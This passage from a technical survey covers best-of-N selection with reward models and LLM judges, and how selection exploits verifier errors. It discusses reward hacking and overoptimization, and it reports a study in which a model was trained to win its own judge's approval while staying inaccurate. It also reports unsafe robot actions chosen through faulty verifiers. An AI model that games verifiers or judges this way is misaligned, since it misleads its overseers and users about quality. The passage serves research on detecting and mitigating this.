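Some solutions reach the right answer despite an error, either because the model corrected the error or because it didn't affect the result. These solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, and two of the studies above grade reward models on them in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues count a reward model as correct if it finds the wrong step. Most of the public process models they tested found it less than 30% of the time, and the best, their own 72-billion-parameter model, found it 58.1% of the time. Lee and colleagues count a reward model as correct if it accepts the solution. Process models did poorly on that test too, while outcome models did better.

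Accepting a solution with a correct answer but a flawed derivation does no harm if the user needs only the final number. But a user who will read or reuse the derivation, such as a teacher, needs a scorer that rejects uncorrected errors, which best-of-N accuracy doesn't measure. A process model can do well in best-of-N by scoring mainly the answer. In four of the public models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step, which usually states the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

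When Gan and colleagues trained their reward model on final-answer labels alone, its average best-of-N accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.4% when they also used step labels. Without step labels, however, its score for finding errors on ProcessBench fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Step labels are therefore worth collecting mainly when the steps themselves need to be checked.

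## Asking a language model to judge the candidates

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, whereas a reward model has to be trained on thousands of solutions to problems with known answers. A system can therefore use a judge on a new kind of problem straight away, and the model that wrote the candidates can also judge them. The judge usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes far more computation than scoring with a reward model.

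### Grades, comparisons and lists

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. A pointwise judge grades each candidate separately, with a mark out of ten or a yes or no. A pairwise judge compares two candidates at a time, and a program is needed to turn the results of many comparisons into a ranking. A listwise judge reads all the candidates in one prompt and returns the number of the best one.

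Listwise judging takes a single call, but the prompt gets longer with every candidate. *GenSelect* (2025) keeps the prompt short by giving the judge a summary of each solution, because early tests found no significant benefit from including the full reasoning. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains a model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose from lists of 2 to 16 candidates, where at least one and at most half are correct. On mathematics and code, the trained model chose better than both a majority vote and the same model with only a prompt. Training may matter, since the untrained judges that Komiyama and colleagues tested on lists of five did no better than a vote.

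### Why single grades bunch together

Pointwise grades tend to cluster at the top of the scale. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a small Qwen model wrote 16 candidates, four of them correct. The model then graded its own programs and gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, including at least eight wrong ones. The selected program passed the examples in the problem but was too slow for large inputs. On another problem, the only correct program got 8 and a wrong one got 10.

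A mark out of ten has no fixed meaning, and a judge that sees only one candidate has nothing to compare it with. Judges also accept wrong answers too readily. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whether individual programs were correct. It recognized 96% of the correct programs as correct but only 62% of the wrong ones as wrong. Wrong programs written by a capable model usually look plausible, and a judge that finds no mistake gives them a high grade.

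Comparing two candidates draws the judge's attention to where they differ. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example from the HMMT contest. The problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution fixes the position of the 7, finds eight arrangements and stops. The other multiplies by the seven positions the 7 can take and gets the correct answer, 56. The first solution looks complete when read alone, but the missing factor of seven is easy to see when the two are compared. Four of five judges preferred the correct solution.

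In an early demonstration from 2025, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 200 of its own candidates per problem. On 500 MATH problems, majority vote solved 460, and choosing the candidate with the best average yes-or-no verdict solved 457. Adding pairwise comparisons among the leading candidates raised the second figure to 467. The average verdict for the top three candidates on MATH was close to 90%, so verdicts alone could hardly separate them. On 15 AIME problems, majority vote solved four, verdicts alone solved seven, and adding comparisons solved only one more. The judge also rewrote each candidate as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before checking it. It misjudged 11% of correct AIME solutions and 12% of wrong ones without this rewriting, compared with 7% of each with it.

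Comparing candidates still requires a capable judge. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of one correct and one wrong solution from the problems their method had struggled with. GPT-4o picked the correct solution 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, about the same as guessing, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, picked it 85% of the time.

### What 86% against 59% means

Zhou and colleagues measured how much comparison helps, using 500 pairs of programs that each had one correct and one wrong solution to the same olympiad problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two programs, it picked the correct one 86% of the time. When it judged each program separately, it got both verdicts right for only 59% of the pairs.

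The two percentages measure different things. Random guessing would score 50% on the comparison but only 25% on the separate verdicts, because both verdicts have to be right. If only one is right, both programs have received the same verdict, and a coin toss between them would pick the correct one half the time. On that basis, the separate verdicts would have selected the correct program for about 79% of the pairs, which reduces the comparison's lead from 27 points to about 7.

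### V1: a tournament with weighted results

In the method Singh and colleagues propose, the model reads two of its own candidates at a time and rates both from 1 to 10. The higher-rated candidate wins, and a wider gap between the ratings makes the result count more. For ratings r_i and r_j, the weight is |r_i − r_j|/9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count a little. A candidate's score is the weight of its wins plus half the weight of its ties, divided by the total weight of its comparisons. If a candidate beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or about 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons.

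Comparing every pair of the 16 candidates would take 120 calls. V1 uses between 16 and 48, in two phases. The coverage phase first pairs candidates at random so that each is compared at least once. It then pairs each candidate that has too few comparisons with the one closest to it in score. This keeps a good candidate from being ranked low because of one unlucky comparison.

The program uses the remaining calls for rounds like those of a Swiss-system chess tournament. In each round, it sorts the candidates by score, pairs candidates with similar scores that have not yet been compared, and updates the scores. Close matches are the most informative because the result of a strong candidate against a weak one is predictable. On 131 programming problems, this pairing method solved 76.3% and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems.

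Singh and colleagues compared V1 with single grades from the same model on the same scale, using 16 candidates per problem. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, V1 raised the share solved from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the small Qwen model. On the 30 HMMT problems, it raised the number solved by three for GPT-OSS-20B (10.0 points) and by two for the Qwen model (6.7 points). V1 used more calls than single grading, but when each method had 64 calls for sampling and judging together, the Qwen model still averaged 45% on code with V1 and about 33% with single grades. V1 still used somewhat more computation for the same number of calls, because the model reads two candidates in each comparison.

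They also trained a model to both write programs and compare them. It solved 53.9% of one set of problems, while a model trained the same way to grade programs one at a time solved 47.4%. During training, the judge earned a reward only if its rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, was within 0.2 of the truth. Without that rule, it learned to give every program a middling score.

### OpenDeepThink: ranking from a few comparisons

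OpenDeepThink starts with 20 candidates and compares each with only four others, chosen at random. A plain win rate would favour candidates that happened to meet weak opponents, so the program gives each candidate a Bradley–Terry score, based on the same formula as the pairwise loss for reward models. It finds the scores that make the observed results most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A candidate with two wins over strong opponents can then rank above one with three wins over weak ones.

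The system also drops the bottom quarter of candidates, has the model revise the rest using the judge's criticisms, and keeps the original versions of the top quarter alongside the revisions. After three such rounds, it compares each candidate with ten others and returns the highest-ranked one. This takes 20 + 3 × (40 + 15) + 100 = 285 calls. On 192 competitive programming problems, a random first-round candidate from Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 61% of the time, the top-ranked first-round candidate 72%, and the final choice 83%.

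Comparison accounts for only part of that gain. On the 64 hardest problems, a random first-round candidate was correct 11% of the time, and the candidate ranked top by comparison was correct 23% of the time. Selecting from the same pool by fourteen yes-or-no verdicts per candidate gave a correct program 26% of the time. Comparisons were no more accurate here, but they took 40 calls instead of 280.

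Zhou and colleagues also gave the single-verdict method its own rounds of rewriting, after which it selected a correct program 41% of the time from a pool in which 33% of programs were correct. OpenDeepThink's final choice was correct 50% of the time, from a pool in which 36% of programs were correct. Selection added 8 points with single verdicts and 14 with comparisons, but that 6-point gap amounts to only a few of the 64 problems.

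Repeated selection can lower accuracy when the judge is unreliable. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of the top-ranked candidate fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of rewriting, while a majority vote over the same candidates gained 3.1 points. Accuracy rose in mathematics and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, which had only eight questions.

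### A knockout judged one aspect at a time

Guan and Du use a knockout tournament that compares candidates in pairs, eliminates the losers, and returns the last one left. Five judges decide each match, and each checks one aspect of the solution with its own method, such as going through the logic step by step or testing edge cases. A judge may abstain, and a coin toss settles ties.

The test used eight candidates per problem. Smaller models judged the candidates, with GPT-5-mini judging those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judging those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

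| Method | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 50.5 | 48.0 |
| Reward model, 8B | 68.0 | 30.1 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts on five aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| Knockout, general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 54.8 | 49.7 |

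The knockout with five aspects did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, including two chess tasks. Its lead over yes-or-no verdicts on HMMT could be due to chance, since HMMT had only 93 problems.

These results also depend on what the judge is asked to check, which can matter as much as whether it is given one candidate or two. When the judges were asked only which solution was better, the knockout did worse than yes-or-no verdicts on specific aspects in nine of the ten combinations where both were tested. It also did worse than a majority vote for Gemini 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks in the table. This qualifies the results from V1, where the prompts for single grades and comparisons were similar.

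### Counting the calls

The number of comparisons depends on the format. A round robin compares every pair of candidates, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N candidates. A knockout takes N − 1, because each comparison eliminates one candidate. The table shows the judge calls for 16 candidates. The last column counts a candidate each time a judge reads it, so it reflects the computation involved better than the number of calls does.

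| Procedure | Judge calls | Candidates read |
|---|---|---|
| One list of all 16 | 1 | 16 |
| One grade each | 16 | 16 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 |
| Knockout, each pair in both orders | 30 | 60 |
| V1, largest budget | 48 | 96 |
| Round robin | 120 | 240 |
| Knockout, five aspects, both orders | 150 | 300 |
| Round robin, both orders | 240 | 480 |

A knockout needs few comparisons because a single loss eliminates a candidate. If only one of 16 candidates is correct, it has to win four matches in a row. If the judge prefers the correct candidate 85% of the time and its errors are independent, that candidate wins the knockout 52% of the time (0.85^4). In a round robin, the correct candidate would win about 13 of its 15 matches on average, while a typical wrong candidate would win about seven, so one or two errors would rarely keep the correct candidate from finishing first.

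In Guan and Du's tests, the five judges together preferred the correct solution in 78–92% of matches between a correct and a wrong one. Redrawing the bracket at random changed the results by only a few points, because most problems had several correct candidates, so others remained if one was eliminated. On the chess tasks, a Swiss format and a double knockout, where a candidate is eliminated after two losses, gave similar results to the single knockout. The formats that need more matches are therefore most likely to be worth using when correct candidates are rare.

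### Good on average, poor at choosing

As with Bahuguna's confidence signals, only differences among a judge's grades for the same prompt help with selection. People often check a judge instead by correlating its grades with trusted scores across many prompts. Suppose two replies to an easy prompt deserve 90 and 80, and two replies to a hard prompt deserve 30 and 20. A judge that gives both easy replies 90 and both hard ones 30 has a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, yet its grades can't identify the better reply to either prompt.

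Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four replies from Llama models, and the dataset included reference scores for them. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 to 100. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts.

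The judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Landesberg also found that the judge's choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different grades on its scale of 0 to 100, so it gave two replies to the same prompt the same grade 67% of the time.

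Rescaling the grades doesn't help, because any adjustment that keeps their order leaves the same reply ranked first. Testing a judge on replies of very uneven quality can also be misleading. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain recovered rose to 67%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the good replies. Judges also vary widely, with GPT-5.2 recovering 69% of the possible gain on 500 of the prompts and Llama-3.3-70B recovering 19%. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so some of this difference may reflect how closely each judge's preferences match them.

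Grading each reply several times is a simple way to break ties. Averaging five grades per reply cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Regrading only the top two replies when their grades were close reached 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

The evidence on comparing replies instead of grading them separately is mixed. On 7,000 pairs of replies, comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the recovered gain from 21% to 61%, though some of those pairs were easy because they included a bad reply. Separate grades did better in small tests that compared each of four replies with every other. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, separate grades recovered 26% of the gain and comparisons 12%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, separate grades recovered 80% and comparisons 69%. GPT-5's separate grades had recovered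 only 21% in the main experiment, so results from so few prompts are weak evidence, but they are still a reason to test a judge on the number of candidates it will be given in use.

### One flawed alternative, then several

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied judges of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They copied records of agents' work and planted one error in each copy, such as a fabricated finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Each judge graded the original and the copy separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher grade. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 46% of the pairs with reasoning errors, 55% of those with tool-use errors and 48% of those with errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that a judge preferred the flawed copies.

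Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed copies at once, as in best-of-N. Some fall was inevitable because the original had to beat every copy. Accuracy fell most on the long records of an agent's steps and less on finished reports, which are shorter and easier to compare. The copies differed from the original in only one place, so this is probably a harder test than choosing among separately written candidates.

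The judge found errors more easily when it graded a single step instead of the whole record. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56%. But the test gave the judge the altered step, while a real system would have to grade every step to find it.

### Order bias and self-preference

The order of the candidates can influence a pairwise judge. In Guan and Du's tests, GPT-5-mini chose the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only 32–36% of the time. When the candidates were Qwen3-8B's solutions to HMMT problems, it chose the first 68% of the time. Because the direction of the bias can change with the candidates, no fixed correction removes it.

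The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Guan and Du keep a preference only if both orders give the same winner, and otherwise pick a winner at random. OpenDeepThink shows each pair once in a random order, which requires no extra calls and turns a consistent bias into random error that averages out over many comparisons.

Judges may also favour their own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024. If the judge wrote all the candidates, a general preference for its own style raises every grade and need not change the ranking. The preference matters more when candidates come from several models, or when the system accepts any candidate above a fixed grade. A model that judges its own work can also approve a wrong answer because of the same misconception that produced it.

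The standard advice is to use a judge from a different model family, though models from different companies also share many errors. Guan and Du had GPT-5-mini judge solutions by Qwen3-8B. The aspect-based knockout solved 31.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 21.3% for a majority vote over the same candidates. But GPT-5-mini is the stronger model, and a majority vote over solutions it wrote itself solved 53.3%, so it was worth trying on its own first, like the more accurate helpers that Ma and Zhang tested.

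## How picking the highest score exploits a verifier's errors

Reward models, test suites and LLM judges all make errors. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to these errors because picking the highest score favors candidates that were scored too high.

### The false-positive ceiling

The effect is easiest to calculate for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Suppose 20% of a model's candidates for a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts on average 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted candidate is correct 69% of the time. If only 2% of the candidates are correct, it accepts 1.8 correct ones and 9.8 wrong ones, and that share falls to 16%.

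Neither figure depends on N. On the harder problem, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate rises from 12% with one candidate to 71% with ten, but an accepted candidate still has only a 16% chance of being correct. If the verifier accepted every correct candidate instead of 90% of them, that chance would rise only to 17%. If it accepted 1% of wrong candidates instead of 10%, the chance would rise to 65%. When a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, every proof it accepts is correct, and more sampling can usually make up for any correct proofs it rejects.

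*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) described this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. The paper used two sets of short programming problems, with the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether the programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. Those models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. Under the same verifier, a model with fewer correct candidates has a lower ceiling, which explains much of the pattern.

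Over a whole test set, the share of returned answers that are wrong can rise with N. Suppose half the problems are like the easier one above and half are like the harder one. With one candidate per problem, 53% of the accepted answers are correct. With so many candidates that the verifier accepts one for every problem, only 42% are correct, because half the answers now come from the harder problems. The system solves 42% of all problems instead of 10%, but it also returns wrong answers to 58% of them instead of 9%.

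Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and returning nothing does neither, the best N in this example is two. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best N was five or lower for all four models they examined, even with free computation. When the harm was smaller relative to the benefit, the best N was much higher for some models.

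### Why the top score is usually too high

When a verifier gives graded scores, the top candidate usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the verifier overrates it. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

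Overrating alone doesn't make best-of-N harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. On average, the share of a candidate's lead over the mean score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If true quality and the verifier's error both have a variance of 1, half of the top-scoring candidate's lead over the average reflects true quality. The top scorer among 100 candidates then has an expected score of 3.5 and an expected true quality of 1.8. Among 10,000 candidates, these rise to 5.4 and 2.7. Sampling more candidates therefore widens the gap between score and quality, but quality keeps rising.

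Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting from a few candidates then favours thorough answers, but selecting from thousands can favour answers that are longer than any in the training data and no better for the extra length.

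### True quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this decline carefully. People couldn't have rated enough answers, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then used those to select answers in best-of-N. As N grew, the small models' scores for the selected answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

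The gain in true score followed the formula

d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

The distance d measures how far selection moves the output from the model's usual answers, and it grows very slowly with N. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

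Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true scores of the outputs they picked declined more slowly. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures the benefit of data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain that selection could reach grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold increase in data. Both studies used a reward model's scores as the truth, so they don't capture how such a model's scores differ from people's judgments.

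A low average error doesn't rule out this failure. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one bad response, which it overrates by one point and which makes up 1% of candidates. Its mean squared error is only 0.01. But a set of 300 candidates includes the bad response 95% of the time, and best-of-N returns it whenever the extra point gives it the highest score.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a construction of this kind to prove a lower bound on regret, which is how much worse the selected outputs are than a better policy's. In the worst case, regret is at least about 0.17 × ε√N, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. The bound grows with √N because a rarer response can have a larger error without changing the average, and drawing more samples is enough to find it. Real reward models with the same average error may do much better.

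### Which candidates get the extreme scores

For problems with right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this to work out when more candidates help. Typical scores matter most when there are few candidates, but with many, the result depends on the upper tails, meaning how often correct and wrong candidates get extremely high scores.

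If both groups' scores are normally distributed, their averages determine the direction at small N and their spreads determine the result at large N.

| Group with the higher average | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy at small N | Accuracy as N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises | Approaches 100% |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises | Approaches 0% |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls | Approaches 100% |
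| Wrong | Wrong | Falls | Approaches 0% |

The second row is reward hacking. The verifier usually ranks correct candidates higher, but the wrong ones vary more, so eventually one of them gets the top score. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong candidates catch up at about

N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose correct candidates score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest score among wrong candidates matches the highest among correct ones at about N = 3,000. If the wrong candidates' standard deviation is 1.75 instead, this happens at about N = 35. A small change in the spread can therefore make a safe N harmful.

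Yano and colleagues tested the theory on Brown and colleagues' pools of 10,000 candidates per problem. Correct candidates had a higher average score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases, and 71% of cases met both conditions for reward hacking. Overall accuracy still rose with more candidates for all four reward models in their detailed results. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. With the same reward model, accuracy fell from about 16% to 4.9% on the problems where hacking occurred, but some decline was inevitable because those problems were selected for hacking.

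The 71% figure probably overstates the danger at practical values of N, because the wrong candidates may catch up only after far more draws than any system would make. A wide spread also doesn't guarantee very high scores. On GSM8K, all six reward models tested gave wrong candidates a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, and low scores widen the spread even though the candidates that get them are never picked. The theory is more useful for explaining why accuracy rises or falls than for predicting it from averages and spreads alone.

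### Convincing a judge

An LLM judge can approve a wrong candidate because it looks right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how selection exploits this. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 1,920 candidate programs, 16 for each of 120 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The same model judged the programs without running them, and Zhou used hidden tests to see which worked.

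With one candidate per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate. When the judge chose from 16, the gap was 58.8 points. The judge approved of about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed the tests, barely more than the 27% for a single candidate. Much of the increase in the gap is arithmetic, because 16 candidates give the judge more chances to find one it approves of.

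Zhou then required the judge to write its own solution before assessing the candidate. The table shows the gap, in points, between approval and the true pass rate at 16 candidates for judges of different sizes.

| Judge | Assesses the candidate directly | Writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

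Committing to a solution before reading the candidate helped the 8B judge but hurt the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For example, when a problem has a single final answer, a judge that solves it independently accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches that same answer, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This limit doesn't hold if the judge reads the candidate first, because the candidate can lead it to the same wrong answer.

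The wording of the prompt also affected the approval rate. Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for the programs it chose was 10.6 points below their test pass rate with a strict prompt and 72.2 points above it with a lenient one. The programs were the same in both cases, so a high approval rate may reflect the prompt more than the quality of the programs.

Training a model to win a judge's approval makes the problem worse. On GSM8K, Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model to produce answers that it would itself approve, and made it answer with little reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other models also accepted many of the new errors. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even when all three had to agree to accept an answer.

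Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before using the candidate reduced that to 1.2%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so its own answers would have been far more accurate than the model's.

### The same effect in robot control

Best-of-N can also select a robot's movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into short sequences of actions for a simulated robot. At each decision, a simulator predicted the results of up to 75 candidate sequences and scored them for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The team added errors to the scoring simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects or an arm that responded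 too strongly, so they could compare its choices with those of an exact simulator.

Across all 60 tasks, the faulty verifiers still helped a little. The share of attempts completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for the exact verifier. The share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, while the exact verifier reduced it to 4.5%, so the faulty verifiers achieved only a small part of the possible improvement in safety.

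Results got worse with more candidates in some groups of tasks. In one group that involved avoiding people, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. The team picked out these groups after seeing the results, although the decline remained when they added more runs. The predicted score also fell in that group, so it isn't a clear case of reward hacking. A clearer case is a task that involved placing a frying pan. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the selected actions increased from 0.12 to 0.20, while their true score stayed near zero. The robot almost never completed this task, though it always did with the exact verifier.

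The most direct evidence comes from unsafe actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. For the noisy simulator, Khattar and colleagues reanalyzed saved decisions using only candidates with no predicted violation. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A filter based on the same predictions can't catch these actions, because the verifier predicted no violation for any of them.

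### Choosing N, or selecting less strictly

The simplest remedy is to stop adding samples before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-N's choices changes direction at most once as N grows, so a search for the best N has at most one peak to find. The theorem also allows quality to rise at every N, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable.

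HedgeTune finds the number of candidates, N, at which true quality peaks, using a sample of candidates that have both a verifier score and a trusted measure of quality. It converts each verifier score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of the candidate that best-of-N selects has density N × u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. HedgeTune uses this density to calculate the average true quality for any N, then solves for the N at which that average stops rising.

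The same method can tune soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very high λ it almost always picks the top-scoring candidate. In the eight-candidate example at the start, where best-of-N returned the wrong answer C, soft best-of-N returns the correct answer B 38% of the time at λ = 0, 47% at λ = 3 and 5% at λ = 20. B does well at moderate values because three candidates with good scores gave that answer. Voting protects against a single outlying score in a similar way.

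Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a verifier that was exact except that it reversed the order of the highest-scoring responses. When the reversal affected the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. They then tested small reward models trained on noisy preferences, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Tuning either N or λ avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model consistently gave worse responses higher scores, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

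HedgeTune therefore needs trusted quality scores in advance for candidates like those the system will see. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could supply them, but the tuning would then carry over that judge's errors. A single setting for all prompts will also be too strict for some and too loose for others.

Soft selection helped the robot modestly. With 75 candidates, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for an arm simulated as too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% for one simulated as too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy positions. The margins of error were about ±3 points, and the best λ differed across the three cases. These figures come from the same tasks used to compare the settings, so they probably overstate the benefit a little.

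Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no trusted scores. After drawing at least 32 candidates for a problem, their program fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the higher one belongs to the correct candidates. If the lower one has the wider spread, the program uses the formula above to estimate how many candidates it can draw before the wrong ones catch up, and stops at that number. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a limit of 8,192 candidates, the rule drew 28% fewer candidates and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. On the problems with hacking, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 16% available at smaller N. The rule is more useful for saving computation than for preventing hacking, and it relies on the scores forming two groups, with the correct candidates in the higher one.

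### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

Pessimism adjusts the scores themselves by estimating how uncertain each one is and subtracting a penalty for that uncertainty. A candidate then has to do well even on a cautious estimate. This addresses the failure in Gao and colleagues' length example, where selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the uncertainty with a second, smaller network. They train it on ordinary responses from the language model to reproduce the values in one of the reward model's internal layers. The network's error is larger for unusual responses than for familiar ones, so it indicates how unusual a response is. They rescale the reward and the error to comparable units, then subtract λ times the error from the reward to get the final score.

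Yu and colleagues contrast this with the method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which limits how far the whole distribution of selected responses can move from the model's usual output. That method guarantees that quality doesn't fall as N grows, but they say it is too conservative in practice and seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

The experiment tested caution with a small Llama model and an older reward model. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 512 candidates.

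| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH subset | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then declined as candidates were added, while caution raised accuracy above that peak. But choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model did almost as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, which were harder. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual responses, and using this reward model did more harm than good on the harder sets.

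Some of the unusual responses may have been in the wrong format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer without the required final line, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format went from 976th to first. The MATH scores are far below the 27% that a single candidate from another small Llama model achieved in Bay and Yearick's data, which also suggests that many responses failed on format. If so, a simple format check might achieve part of the same gain.

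Caution requires example prompts, the model's responses and access to the reward model's internal layers, but not correct answers. However, a user would want some problems with known answers to choose λ, since accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was 72.5% at λ = 0.2 and 81.0% at λ = 0.8. The penalty can also remove good candidates, because a correct answer that appears only once may look unusual too.

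## Combining votes with verifier scores

Verifiers tend to make their worst errors on unusual candidates. When a program can compare final answers, the vote counts show which answers are unusual, so a selection rule can check the counts and the verifier's scores against each other. Combining the two takes almost no extra computation once the system has scored the candidates.

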